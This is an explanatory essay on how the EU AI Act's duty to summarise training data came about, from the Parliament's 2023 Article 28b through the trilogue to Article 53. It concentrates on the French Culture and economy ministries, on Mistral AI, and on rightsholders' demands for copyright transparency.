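# The French Culture Ministry and copyright transparency for AI training data in the EU AI Act

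## How training-data disclosure entered the AI Act, up to June 2023

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty goes back to an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. When the EU institutions then negotiated the final text, the French Culture Ministry, which is responsible for copyright and speaks for authors and publishers, had different interests from the economy ministry, which wanted light rules for Europe's young AI companies.

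### Copying, mining and the opt-out

To build a language model, a developer collects large numbers of books, articles and web pages, stores and cleans them, and splits them into short fragments. A program then predicts each fragment from the ones before it and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after every error. The finished model consists of these weights, and nobody can extract a list of titles from them. But the developer first had to store a copy of every work. Manteghi (2024), in *Will the AI Act Bring More Clarity*, traces the legal problem to this copying, because EU law reserves reproduction to the author. A developer therefore needs either a licence or an exception.

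The directive on copyright in the digital single market (European Union, 2019) already contained an exception that seemed to fit. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for "text and data mining", which means any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns or trends. The person doing the mining must have lawful access to the work, for example through a subscription or because it is freely available online, and the rightsholder must not have opted out by reserving its use. For material on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to opt out, which in practice can be metadata or a site's terms and conditions. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

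The line between the two exceptions was already unclear in 2023. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had apparently paid a German non-profit, LAION, to assemble its training data. Quintais (2023), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, thought it more likely than not that at least part of this work fell under Article 4, where the opt-out applies.

Quintais, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, describes the disagreement that spring over whether the opt-out was a good arrangement. Paul Keller expected opt-outs to strengthen rightsholders' bargaining position and lead to paid licences. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow expected the large publishers and labels to make artists sign away their "training rights" for little money, so that the gains would go to companies that were already dominant. Bersh argues in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that the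 Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, grants protection automatically and forbids states to make it depend on a formality such as a duty to opt out.

Both camps faced the problem that authors can hardly enforce an opt-out without knowing what a developer copied. Stable Diffusion's training dataset was public, so artists could search its images on a website called HaveIBeenTrained. The company that ran the site said that more than a billion artworks had been removed from the training set by late April 2023. Most leading developers offered nothing comparable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, mentioned publicly available and licensed data but gave no further details, citing competition and safety.

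### What a publisher could prove in 2023

A Paris publisher might have put a machine-readable reservation of rights on its website in 2022. If one of its editors found the next spring that a chatbot could summarise a dozen of the publisher's novels, including their minor characters, the editor might suspect that the developer had copied the books.

The publisher could prove that it held the rights, that it had opted out, and when. Its server logs might show which crawlers had visited. But publishers rarely put the full text of a novel on their own sites, so a developer that had the text probably got it elsewhere. Freshfields' *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), a law firm's commentary from May of that year, records the creative industries' complaint that developers could get round an opt-out by taking the material from another database. If that database was a pirate library,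 the developer had no lawful access and the exception failed whether or not anyone had opted out. This was the publisher's best argument, but it depended on where the developer had got the text, which was the fact the publisher was least able to discover.

The chatbot's answers were weak evidence, since a plot summary might derive from reviews or an encyclopedia. A long passage reproduced word for word would be much stronger evidence, but Quintais describes such memorisation as rare, and notes that even the artists suing Stability AI in the United States conceded that its images were unlikely to match a particular training image closely. The publisher also needed to establish when and where the copying happened. A copy made in 2021, before the reservation, might still fall under the exception. If the copying happened on American servers, the company could invoke fair use, the flexible American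 exception, and Quintais ranks US law among the most permissive in the world for mining.

Under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a court could order the developer to produce evidence, but the claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that supports the claim. A claimant with only a suspicion and a plot summary might not meet that requirement.

Meta's February 2023 paper on its LLaMA model named a collection called Books3 among the training data but listed no titles. The name was enough for outsiders to check what the collection contained, because they could get a copy. In August, the journalist Alex Reisner examined it for *The Atlantic* and found more than 170,000 books. If the collection had been private, a publisher would have learned much less from the name alone.

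### From the Commission's proposal to Article 28b

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 without any rule on disclosing training data. Its transparency article, Article 52, required that people be told when they were dealing with a machine or looking at a deep fake. Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* shows the gap by printing that article beside the Parliament's amendments. Freshfields finds the omission unsurprising, since the mining exception was so new that member states were still within the two years they had to write it into national law. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out that the proposal also came before the public launch of the first generative AI tools. The member states, meeting in the Council, fixed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so only the Parliament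 was still working on its text.

In a draft of 14 April 2023, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI*, members of the European Parliament defined a "foundational model" as one trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. They added the copyright clause within weeks, after authors' and performers' organisations had called for safeguards. The leaked version that Quintais discussed on 9 May required providers to publish "a summary" of their copyrighted training data. The version Freshfields described a week later required a "sufficiently detailed summary". Two committees adopted the draft in May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The plenary adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act* (2023) described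 the copyright duty as a last-minute proposal with no parallel anywhere in the world, and Quintais objected that nobody had assessed its impact.

Article 28b(4)(c) of the European Parliament's text required providers to "document and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of "training data protected under copyright law". Negotiators later argued over much of this wording.

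The disclosure duty applied to providers of foundation models used for generative AI and to companies that adapted somebody else's foundation model into a generative system. It did not apply to ordinary users, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* explains. Article 28b made no exception for small companies, and its first paragraph expressly included models released under free and open-source licences. It therefore covered Mistral AI, which the French researchers Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded in Paris in April 2023. The company raised €105 million in its first funding round that June. It planned to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and published the first, Mistral 7B, in September.

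The object of the summary was the use of protected data, and this was the clause's weakest point. Europe has no copyright register. The threshold of originality is low, so a holiday blog qualifies as readily as a novel, and ownership differs from country to country. Freshfields observes that deciding whether a given text is protected takes legal analysis and sometimes a lawsuit. Quintais concluded that if the Parliament wanted an itemised list of works with their owners, nobody could comply. For billions of scraped web pages that seems right. It is less convincing for books, which mostly come with a title, an author and an ISBN, and a developer that had downloaded a collection of novels could have listed a good part of it. (The final Act avoids the difficulty by speaking of the content used for training, protected or not.)

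The clause did not say what purpose the summary had to be "sufficiently detailed" for. The Paris publisher would want titles, while a developer might offer one sentence about "licensed and publicly available books". Freshfields expected this vagueness to lead to both too much and too little disclosure, and could not tell how often a provider would have to update its summary. Quintais suggested starting from the purpose of the duty. If it was meant to make opt-outs effective, rightsholders needed access to datasets and common standards for reserving their works, and a duty of best efforts might work better than one that nobody could fulfil.

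The Parliament chose to make the summary public, although the same article required providers only to keep their technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Competitors as well as rightsholders would therefore be able to read the summary. The neighbouring Article 28 included a safeguard for trade secrets (confidential business information protected by law), but it applied only for the purposes of that article, and Article 28b, which required the summary, had no equivalent. Freshfields left open how a provider could publish enough for rightsholders without revealing its own secrets. It said a breach could cost up to €10 million or 2 per cent of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

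The clause also applied without prejudice to copyright law. A summary could give publishers evidence of copying, but it would not make unlawful copying lawful or entitle anyone to payment.

### The trilogue and the French position

The June vote settled only the Parliament's negotiating position. An EU law of this type needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which they usually reach in trilogues, closed meetings where their negotiators and the Commission work towards a common text. The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on 14 June, straight after the vote. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 17 October, shows that politicians settle the large questions in a few sessions, while officials draft the wording in technical meetings in between. The officials work from a table with one column each for the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's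 position and the Council's position, and a fourth, headed "Draft Agreement", for the emerging compromise (Council of the EU, 2023).

The government holding the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for all the member states. Sweden held it until the end of June 2023, followed by Spain. To make concessions beyond its mandate, the presidency first consults national officials in a working party, which for the AI Act is the one on telecommunications and the information society. It then asks the member states' ambassadors for a revised mandate. National governments can push to strengthen or weaken a clause during this process, before the next trilogue rather than in it. The Council decides by qualified majority, and a blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France has about 15 per cent, so it needs allies to block a decision.

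France also needs a single position. The French government's *Décret 2005-1283* (2005) makes the General Secretariat for European Affairs (SGAE), a small office under the Prime Minister, responsible for preparing it. The SGAE brings the interested ministries together, looks for a compromise and sends instructions to the French negotiators in Brussels. Marin (2016), in *Un rapprochement du Secrétariat général du gouvernement et du Secrétariat général*, describes a centralised and standardised process built on such compromises. *Définir la position de la France*, a study of the SGAE's predecessor, describes a less orderly process in which officials sent by their ministries struggle, conciliate and arbitrate. When the ministries can't agree, the Prime Minister's office decides, and the President may intervene on a sensitive file.

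The AI Act came to the French government as a matter of digital policy. In 2023 the minister for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot, served under the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, so the economy ministry was the natural lead. The Culture Ministry leads on copyright, but copyright was one sub-paragraph in a package of more than 700 amendments, and easy to trade away for something the lead ministry cared about more. The formal rules also slightly favour the economy ministry. Under the 2005 decree, the economy minister has a permanent seat on the ministerial committee for European questions, whereas the culture minister attends when the agenda concerns culture. A minister who loses the argument can still give interviews, but the French ambassador negotiates on the SGAE's instructions.

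## Two ministries and one French position, June to December 2023

Rima Abdul Malak was France's culture minister throughout the trilogue. She became President Emmanuel Macron's culture adviser in November 2019, joined the government in May 2022 and left it in January 2024, according to *Rima Abdul Malak*, a profile by the speakers' agency Minds. Authors and publishers looked to her to defend Article 28b(4)(c), the Parliament's clause on summarising copyrighted training data. Accounts conflict on whether she did, and little is on record in her own words.

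### The culture minister's expert group

The best-documented act of the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, was to launch a committee on generative AI on 19 September 2023 to help the government revise its national strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led the committee, which had 13 other members. One was Alexandra Bensamoun, a professor at Paris-Saclay who specialises in intellectual property. Two others had ties to Mistral: Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a shareholder.

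When it announced the committee, the Ministère de la Culture (2023) said that Abdul Malak was also forming a separate group of five on AI in the cultural sector. Bensamoun, one of the five, would present the group's work to the prime minister's committee. The other four were the economist Antonin Bergeaud, the composer Benoît Carré, the entrepreneur Marion Carré and Bruno Patino, the president of the broadcaster Arte.

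Copyright was one of the group's five subjects. The experts were to consider how the law should change to protect authors while AI developed. The other four subjects were what AI could do for artists, the reliability of information, the promotion of French-language works and the effect on creative jobs. The announcement does not mention the AI Act. Both bodies had until March 2024 to make their recommendations, but the EU negotiators hoped to finish in December. If the group kept to this timetable, its recommendations would come too late to supply the French position on Article 28b. But the group did give the ministry a copyright lawyer, with a mandate from the minister, on a committee where Mistral was well represented.

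The Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property (CSPLA), a standing body with more than 100 members, also advised the ministry on copyright. Its *Rapport d'activité 2023* records two plenary meetings that year. The minister's chief of staff, Emmanuel Marcovitch, addressed the first, on 11 July. The second, on 11 December, two days after the trilogue ended, included an update on work on AI and culture. The council published two reports in 2023, one on open access to scientific articles and one on art forgeries. The economy ministry has two representatives on the council, so officials from both ministries could regularly discuss copyright there, outside the formal process for settling EU positions.

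Abdul Malak appeared before both houses of the French Parliament in late October to defend her 2024 budget. She told the Sénat on 24 October that the budget should help the cultural sector embrace new technologies. The next day, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 12* (2023), she listed AI among the challenges the national music centre needed money to meet. At the same hearing, the left-wing MP Sarah Legrain asked whether France would "finally" demand respect for copyright at European level, through data transparency and rightsholders' consent. Legrain evidently thought France had not yet done so, four months into the trilogue.

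The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity, an alliance of cultural organisations, was more complimentary. In a statement issued during the negotiations, it called the minister's recent announcements encouraging and a "positive commitment". It was referring to a mission to protect copyright, promote French-language culture and measure the effects of AI on creative work, which was probably the group of five under another name. The Coalition quoted nothing she had said about the disclosure duty. It asked the government to speak clearly in favour of transparency in the Council, and said that failing to defend minimum rules would be unacceptable. The praise seems partly an attempt to hold the minister to something she had not yet promised.

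Electron Libre, a French news site that covers the cultural industries, judged her far more harshly, calling her last speech as minister "strikingly lackadaisical". According to the site, she did not dare to admit to an audience of authors that she did not support the transparency obligation, and spoke evasively instead. The site was openly hostile to the government's position, and the same article named Macron, Barrot and Le Maire as the people the obligation did not suit.

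It is credible that the culture minister avoided the subject, since it is hard to find a dated statement in which she endorsed Article 28b, either in the French Parliament or in the Council where the EU's culture ministers meet. The claim that she opposed the duty is a guess. She would have had reason to be vague in front of authors whether she agreed with Le Maire or had lost the argument to him, because she was bound by the government's position. No known document shows what her ministry argued in the meetings where officials prepared that position. Given its responsibilities, the Culture Ministry may well have fought for disclosure inside the government in 2023, but nobody has shown that it did.

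### The economy ministry's case

The economy ministry's reasoning is easier to document. Barrot summed it up before the upper house on 20 December (Sénat, 2023). Speaking for Le Maire as well as himself, he said that Europe had fallen behind the American internet giants and had to get ahead in AI to escape their hold, since technological domination comes before economic and political domination. He added that AI designed in Europe, on European principles, was the best protection for citizens and companies, as well as artists and journalists.

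This argument does not address a French novelist's concern. A developer in Paris and one in California copy books for training in the same way, and if neither discloses its data, the novelist knows equally little about what each has copied.

Constance Le Grip, an MP from Macron's party, Renaissance, gave a fuller version of the competitiveness argument to the National Assembly's European affairs committee on 15 November. Le Grip (2023) argued in *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle* that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks. She said heavy obligations on the models themselves would come too early in the chain from model to finished product and could stop a European industry from forming. She also wanted lighter obligations for start-ups than for the largest companies. On copyright, she said the EU already had a very protective directive and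 should not go back on it, but she accepted that the debate over paying for training data was not entirely settled.

The AI Act was to cover any provider that put a model on the EU market, wherever it was based, so OpenAI and Mistral would both have had to publish a summary. The competitiveness argument is therefore strongest when it is about company size. Documenting a training set takes staff and lawyers, which is a heavier burden for a company with a few dozen employees than for Google. This supports giving small companies a simpler form or a longer deadline more than it supports dropping the duty for everyone.

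Renaissance was not united on the question either. *Initiatives to regulate AI in relation to audiovisual communication and copyright* (Blocman, 2023) reports that on 12 September several of its MPs had tabled a bill that went much further than Article 28b. The bill would have required authorisation from authors or rightsholders before AI software could take in a protected work. AI-generated works would have had to name the authors whose works had contributed to them, and where the sources were uncertain, the company behind the system would have paid a tax to a collecting society.

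On 30 October, France, Germany and Italy issued a joint press release calling for less administrative burden and simpler European procedures. The French government's own line became clearer in November, when Reuters reported on an unofficial paper that the three countries had agreed. *Generative AI, Copyright, and the Latest AI Act* (2023), an article by the Paris law firm DDG, summarises the paper. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to write model cards, short documents that give information such as a model's intended uses and known limits. An AI governance body would help to draw up guidelines and check how developers applied them, with no sanctions at first.

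Copyright is not among these reported points. DDG only infers, from the general approach, that the three governments would probably not have favoured a copyright transparency duty. The paper could still have ended that duty, because the Parliament had placed the copyright clause in Article 28b, which covered foundation models. If codes of conduct had replaced the whole article, the clause would have gone too unless someone preserved it. A model card might have included some information about training data, but publishers would have had no legal right to any particular level of detail. A developer that left the information out would have faced no penalty, at least initially, whereas the Parliament's text provided for fines in the millions.

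The trade secrets argument appears on record slightly later. Shortly before the member states voted on the final text in early February 2024, COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, cited a report in *Le Monde* that the French government thought the summary would violate the business secrets of developers such as Mistral. The concern has some basis. Developers draw on much the same public web, and a model's quality depends partly on how its makers choose, filter and mix their sources. A young company with less computing power than Google may depend more on those choices. But a publisher that wants to know whether a developer copied its novels does not need to know how the sources were filtered or mixed. A list of titles, or of the collections they came from, would reveal much less, although competitors could still use it to find good data.

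Critics attributed the French position to Le Maire, the economy minister. In May 2024, an opposition MP called his stance on copyright incomprehensible in a written question, *Protéger le droit d'auteur face à l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Blanc, 2024). The government passed the question to the Culture Ministry.

### The letters of autumn 2023

Rightsholders had suspected since September that France was working against the clause. On 29 September the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles, a coalition of more than seventy organisations, wrote to Borne, whose office settles disagreements between ministries. The signatories included the main authors' societies, the publishers' association, film and music producers, press groups, booksellers and trade unions. The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity also signed, so its praise for Abdul Malak did not mean it trusted the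 whole government. Copies went to Le Maire, Abdul Malak and Barrot, to the European commissioner Thierry Breton and to the two chairs of the new AI committee.

In the letter, the organisations urged France to defend and improve Article 28b(4) in the trilogue rather than rally some of the member states against it. They offered no evidence that such an effort was under way, but they had probably heard something about one, or they would not have raised the possibility. The Franco-German-Italian paper two months later showed that their fear was reasonable.

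They also thought the Parliament's clause was much too weak. They wanted developers to replace the summary with a detailed list of the works used and their sources, and to keep it available to rightsholders. They said this would require no new intellectual property rules. The list was meant to make existing rights enforceable, for example when a developer had used illegal copies, ignored an opt-out, or taken over a project that began as research and put it to commercial use. The last case mattered a good deal to them because rightsholders can't opt out of the research exception.

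A list for rightsholders would have been more detailed than the Parliament's summary and less public, which might have eased concerns about trade secrets. But almost anyone can be a rightsholder, including a competitor that publishes a company blog, so the arrangement would have needed rules on who could request which information.

The collective dismissed the claim that transparency would make France miss its chance in AI, and said that developers could easily keep records of their sources. DDG disagreed, for much the same reasons as Freshfields and Quintais in the spring. The collective and DDG were partly talking about different tasks. A developer that starts early can log which collections it downloads and when with little effort, but listing individual works from the open web is much harder.

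On 17 November about 80 organisations from publishing, music, film and television, the visual arts and photography sent the government another text. They called transparency the only guarantee that developers would respect the rights of citizens and creators, and they wanted it for both training data and generated content. DDG quotes their "astonishment" at France's reported position on foundation models, which they no longer treated as a possible rumour.

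On 23 November, a few days later, about fifteen European organisations of journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters made similar demands, calling on the negotiators in Brussels to put transparency back at the centre of the talks. Mangin reports in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* that they wanted companies that deploy AI to prove that its training had complied with the law. This would have shifted the burden of proof from publishers to those companies.

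The French technology industry replied on 27 November with *Intelligence artificielle*, a declaration by Numeum, the trade body for digital companies. Numeum argued that the AI Act was about product safety and was the wrong law for dealing with copyright. It wanted a proper debate among experts on the relationship between AI and copyright, and a study of the likely effects. The negotiators planned to finish on 6 December, and Numeum did not want them to settle such a question at the last minute. It warned that small companies and start-ups would be the first to suffer from what it called an "AI Copyright Act".

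Numeum's complaint about the missing impact study was fair, and Quintais had already made it in the spring. Numeum also argued that the 2019 directive already gave rightsholders a right to object, and that the existing law worked because many had recently used that right. This argument was weaker, because using the right shows that rightsholders know how to object but not that developers then leave their works out.

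The declaration also proposed that the two industries work together on "a coherent and protective French position". Numeum evidently did not think that France had such a position on copyright. An order of 8 December made Numeum an alternate member of the CSPLA, the Culture Ministry's advisory council.

### Mistral AI, Cédric O and the Senate

Mistral's interests and the economy ministry's arguments were so close that critics asked which had come first. In June 2023 Cédric O, who had been the minister responsible for digital affairs until 2022, signed an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's draft would endanger the continent's competitiveness. In November Mensch wrote on X that Mistral wanted the AI Act to regulate the products that companies build with AI. He compared foundation models to programming languages, which nobody regulates. His argument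 was about safety rules, but it had the same implication for authors as the Franco-German-Italian paper, since a law that covered only finished products would have placed few requirements on how developers trained the underlying models.

In the Senate on 20 December, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised O's role. She cited press reports of his spectacular gains from his shares in Mistral, and said American interests were heavily represented in the company. She accused him of influencing the French position on the AI Act and trying to weaken the text, and asked how someone with such an interest could sit on a committee that advised the government.

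Barrot answered that the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, which monitors conflicts of interest among former ministers, was responsible for that question. He denied that private interests had dictated the French position. He said the government had listened to everyone concerned and followed only the general interest.

His denial is hard to test. O's financial stake gave him a motive to influence the government, and his committee seat and former colleagues there gave him the opportunity. The committee was probably not the main route, because its recommendations were not due until March 2024. But the government wanted a national AI champion, so it had its own reasons to oppose strict rules for foundation models and might have done so even if O had never bought a share. One would expect the company and the ministry to agree closely in either case. Showing that Mistral changed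 the French position would require knowing that position before the company began to lobby, and the government did not publish its negotiating instructions.

Morin-Desailly replied that O had not declared Mistral to the High Authority, which had earlier opposed his recruitment by the technology company Atos, and that the matter had troubled Commissioner Breton. She asked Barrot to make sure the European text struck a fair balance between innovation and fundamental principles, and told him that the creative and media sectors were counting on him. Senators from every group except the one allied with Macron applauded.

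## From the December 2023 deal to Article 53

When Morin-Desailly questioned Barrot on 20 December, the negotiators had already agreed on the copyright rules. The last trilogue began on 6 December, and the institutions announced a provisional agreement on the 9th. It would require providers of general-purpose AI models, the new name for foundation models, to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary would follow a template from the AI Office, a new Commission body that would supervise these models.

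### The copyright terms of the deal

Within days of the deal, Paul Keller, who had expected opt-outs to help rightsholders negotiate, analysed its terms in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise*, published by Wolters Kluwer. No consolidated text existed yet, so Keller worked from a compromise proposal that Politico had published on 6 December.

The summary now covered all training content, so developers would no longer have to work out which texts were under copyright. The negotiators had also added a recital, a numbered paragraph at the start of an EU law that guides its interpretation but creates no duties of its own. Under the recital, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. A developer could list its main datasets, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in prose.

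Keller thought this answered most complaints about the burden on developers, and that outsiders would still learn enough to tell whether a developer had lawful access to its material. The second claim seems optimistic. A publisher that found Books3 on such a list would learn something useful, but if the developer had collected the same novels from scattered websites, it could describe them as part of its web data, and the publisher would learn little.

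The duty to have a policy attracted less attention, but it weakened one of rightsholders' main legal arguments, although the deal also gave them a new source of evidence. Some rightsholders held that the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover AI training at all, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) recalls that they had hired legal experts to make the case. The deal required developers to respect opt-outs under that exception, which makes little sense unless the exception covers training. Keller expected this to end the dispute.

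### France's resistance in January 2024

France, Germany and Italy had asked for codes of conduct in November, but the December agreement set binding rules instead. The three governments declined to endorse the deal before the winter holiday, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*.

In January 2024 officials aligned the recitals with the articles. Negotiators had already closed the articles, so governments could still seek changes mainly in the recitals. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency from Spain, presented the final text on 24 January and told the member states to take it or leave it. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in Euractiv that France tried to delay the vote and to find enough allies to win concessions or even reject the deal. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why EU lawmakers won't allow the AI Act to fall*, a French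 official told Politico that France wanted to reopen the trilogue. An EU official told the same publication that the other member states did not share the views of France, Germany and Italy.

In the last week of January, Mangin reported that copyright was important to the French government. Electron Libre accused the government of lobbying other member states to vote for an AI Act without any protection for creators. On 30 January, COMMUNIA, citing *Le Monde*, described a narrower demand to replace the public summary with a third party that would centralise rightsholders' requests to technology companies. A government source had told the newspaper that the summary might reveal "recettes de fabrication", or manufacturing recipes.

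Under this scheme, the Paris publisher would have sent its question, perhaps with a list of titles, to the third party, which would have put it to the developer and passed back an answer. The publisher could not have looked up a developer's summary online, and competitors, journalists and researchers would have seen nothing. In its account, COMMUNIA did not say whether the third party could have inspected the training data, or what a developer would have risked by giving a false answer. It assumed that the AI Office would be the third party.

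The scheme might have served the publisher better than the deal in one respect, because a publisher asking about a dozen novels could in principle get an answer about those novels, which a list of large datasets cannot provide. French cultural organisations had asked in September for a detailed list that only rightsholders could consult, but they wanted developers to prepare it in advance. A publisher that depends on requests must suspect a particular developer, then ask, and then trust the reply.

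COMMUNIA called the plan a response to a problem that did not exist. It argued that the deal required a list of ingredients, not a recipe. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every bottle sold in the EU and still keeps its formula secret. The comparison works, but it also shows how little a list can reveal. The bottle lists only "natural flavourings" for the part of the formula that the company guards, and a developer could be just as vague about the books in its dataset.

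COMMUNIA also argued that researchers and policymakers need to know what went into a model to understand how it behaves. It thought rightsholders would mostly use answers given to them privately as leverage in negotiations with developers. It added that no office could mediate between developers and all rightsholders, since almost everyone who publishes online is one. This practical objection is the hardest to answer, because although collecting societies could have bundled their members' requests, most people whose writing is on the web don't belong to one.

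### The vote of 2 February and the French conditions

The French government lost its remaining allies in the week before the vote. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, dropped his objections on 30 January, and Italy, which held the G7 presidency and had no leading AI start-up to defend, chose not to oppose the text. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it.

Foo, reporting for Reuters, described France as the last holdout and wrote that France had secured "strict conditions", including a balance between transparency and business secrets. The information came partly from an EU diplomatic official who asked not to be named. The official minutes, the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024), give less support to the word "conditions" because they list statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission, but none by France.

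The European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024) addressed the French concern by linking the template to a balance between trade secrets and the ability of copyright holders and others to enforce their rights. It also said that the AI Office should give developers detailed guidance on the summary. The news service Table.Media reported that Germany and France had specifically asked the Commission to act on practical questions. The French government therefore seems to have obtained a promise about how the AI Office would carry out a task that the Act already gave it. Briganti (2024), writing for the Italian agency ANSA, concluded that France had postponed its doubts about trade secrets to the implementation phase.

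In May, when the Council was about to adopt the Act, France issued a statement repeating its support for the Commission's declaration (Council of the European Union, *Adoption of the legislative act*, 2024). It asked for a template and guidelines that would protect business confidentiality while making it easier for copyright holders to exercise their rights. It did not mention a third party.

Rachida Dati had replaced Abdul Malak as culture minister in January. Isabelle Rauch, an MP from Horizons, a party allied with Macron's, asked her to guarantee that France would respect the balance of the text when applying it. In her answer, published on 8 February in the Assemblée nationale's *IA Act*, Dati called copyright the foundation of the French model of support for creators. She said the government had paid attention to the balance between creators' rights and business secrecy, in particular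 to encourage innovation. She added that it was pointless to set innovation against copyright. She described the Act as only a first step and announced that the CSPLA would lead a wider discussion.

Dati mentioned neither the summary nor transparency. According to Electron Libre, her predecessor had evaded the subject in her last speech. Dati took a position, but it was the compromise the Commission had stated a few days earlier, and it included the economy ministry's main concern. It therefore does not show what her own ministry would have preferred.

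### What Article 53 requires

The Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024 and, according to a note by the Council of the EU, the text reflected the institutions' agreement. The Council adopted it on 21 May. In the final numbering, the two copyright duties became Article 53(1)(c) and (d), and the recitals explaining them became 105 to 108.

Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. Recital 105 restates the existing rules on the text and data mining exception and opt-outs. The Act leaves those rules unchanged but adds a regulator that can fine a provider for not having a proper policy.

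Recital 106 extends the policy duty to models trained outside the EU. A provider that wants to sell its model in Europe should comply wherever it made its copies, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules. Taylor Wessing compares the EU to a host who sets the rules for anyone playing in the backyard, and finds this approach easiest to defend for data that originates in the EU. But copyright is territorial, as Raue's *The New AI Act and its Implications on Copyright* points out, so the law of the country where the copying happens applies. Keller doubted whether a recital in a law outside the copyright framework could get around this.

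If a Californian company copied the Paris publisher's novels on American servers and ignored the publisher's opt-out, it might therefore breach the AI Act without infringing French copyright. The Commission could fine the company, but the publisher might have no claim for damages in France.

Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. As in the December text, Recital 107 provides that the summary should list the main datasets by name and describe other sources in prose. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. The recital also requires "due account" of trade secrets and provides that the template should be simple. Taylor Wessing describes the result as a compromise, in which the Act confirms that developers can rely on the mining exception but makes them document what they used.

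Article 53 gives regulators access to more information than publishers. It also requires technical documentation that covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it. The provider has to give this documentation only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only when they request it. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but does not examine the data work by work for copyright compliance. Copyright enforcement remains separate, so a publisher still has to take its own case to court.

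Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk, but they keep both copyright duties. Recital 104 explains that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. Mistral therefore still had to publish the training data summary for its open-weight models. Under recital 109, smaller companies may get simplified ways to comply so that the cost is not excessive.

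### Whose changes were they?

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Provisional agreement, December 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the summary covers | Use of training data protected by copyright | All content used for training | All content used for training |
| Level of detail | "Sufficiently detailed", with no explanation | "Sufficiently detailed"; main datasets listed, other sources in prose | As in December, but only "generally" comprehensive |
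| For whom | The public, no purpose given | The public | The public, with rightsholders' enforcement as a stated purpose |
| Trade secrets | No protection in Article 28b | Uncertain; a clause was in the draft by 21 January 2024 | Recital 107 requires "due account" of them |

A phrase about helping copyright holders enforce their rights was added in the six weeks after Politico published its text. Keller's quotation from that text goes straight from "technically detailed" to the example of listing datasets. In the draft of 21 January, which Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024) reproduces, the phrase appears between the two.

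The trade-secret clause opens the same sentence and may have been added at the same time. Keller's quotation starts just after the point where the clause would appear, so it doesn't show whether the clause was already there. COMMUNIA did not quote the clause on 30 January, although it would have been the best evidence for its argument that the text already protected trade secrets. Perhaps it was still working from the older version. If both phrases were new in January, they look like a bargain that gave developers the trade-secret clause and rightsholders the other phrase.

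Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* credits France with getting a clause on business secrecy into a recital. The economy ministry told the agency that the French position had become favourable "because we have been heard". The claim is plausible, because the clause matches what the government wanted and member states were trying to influence the recitals in those weeks. But the ministry also had every reason to present the vote as a success after failing to stop it. A note beside the recital in the January draft lists the General Secretariat of the Council ("GSC") as the origin of the text. This is consistent with pressure from a government, but the same note appears beside most of the neighbouring recitals and names no country.

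The timing also limits how much France can have won at the end. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), which contains the text that ambassadors approved on 2 February, has the same wording for the copyright recital as the 21 January draft. The pressure that the press reported in late January brought no further change to the recital, but it may have helped to produce the Commission's statement.

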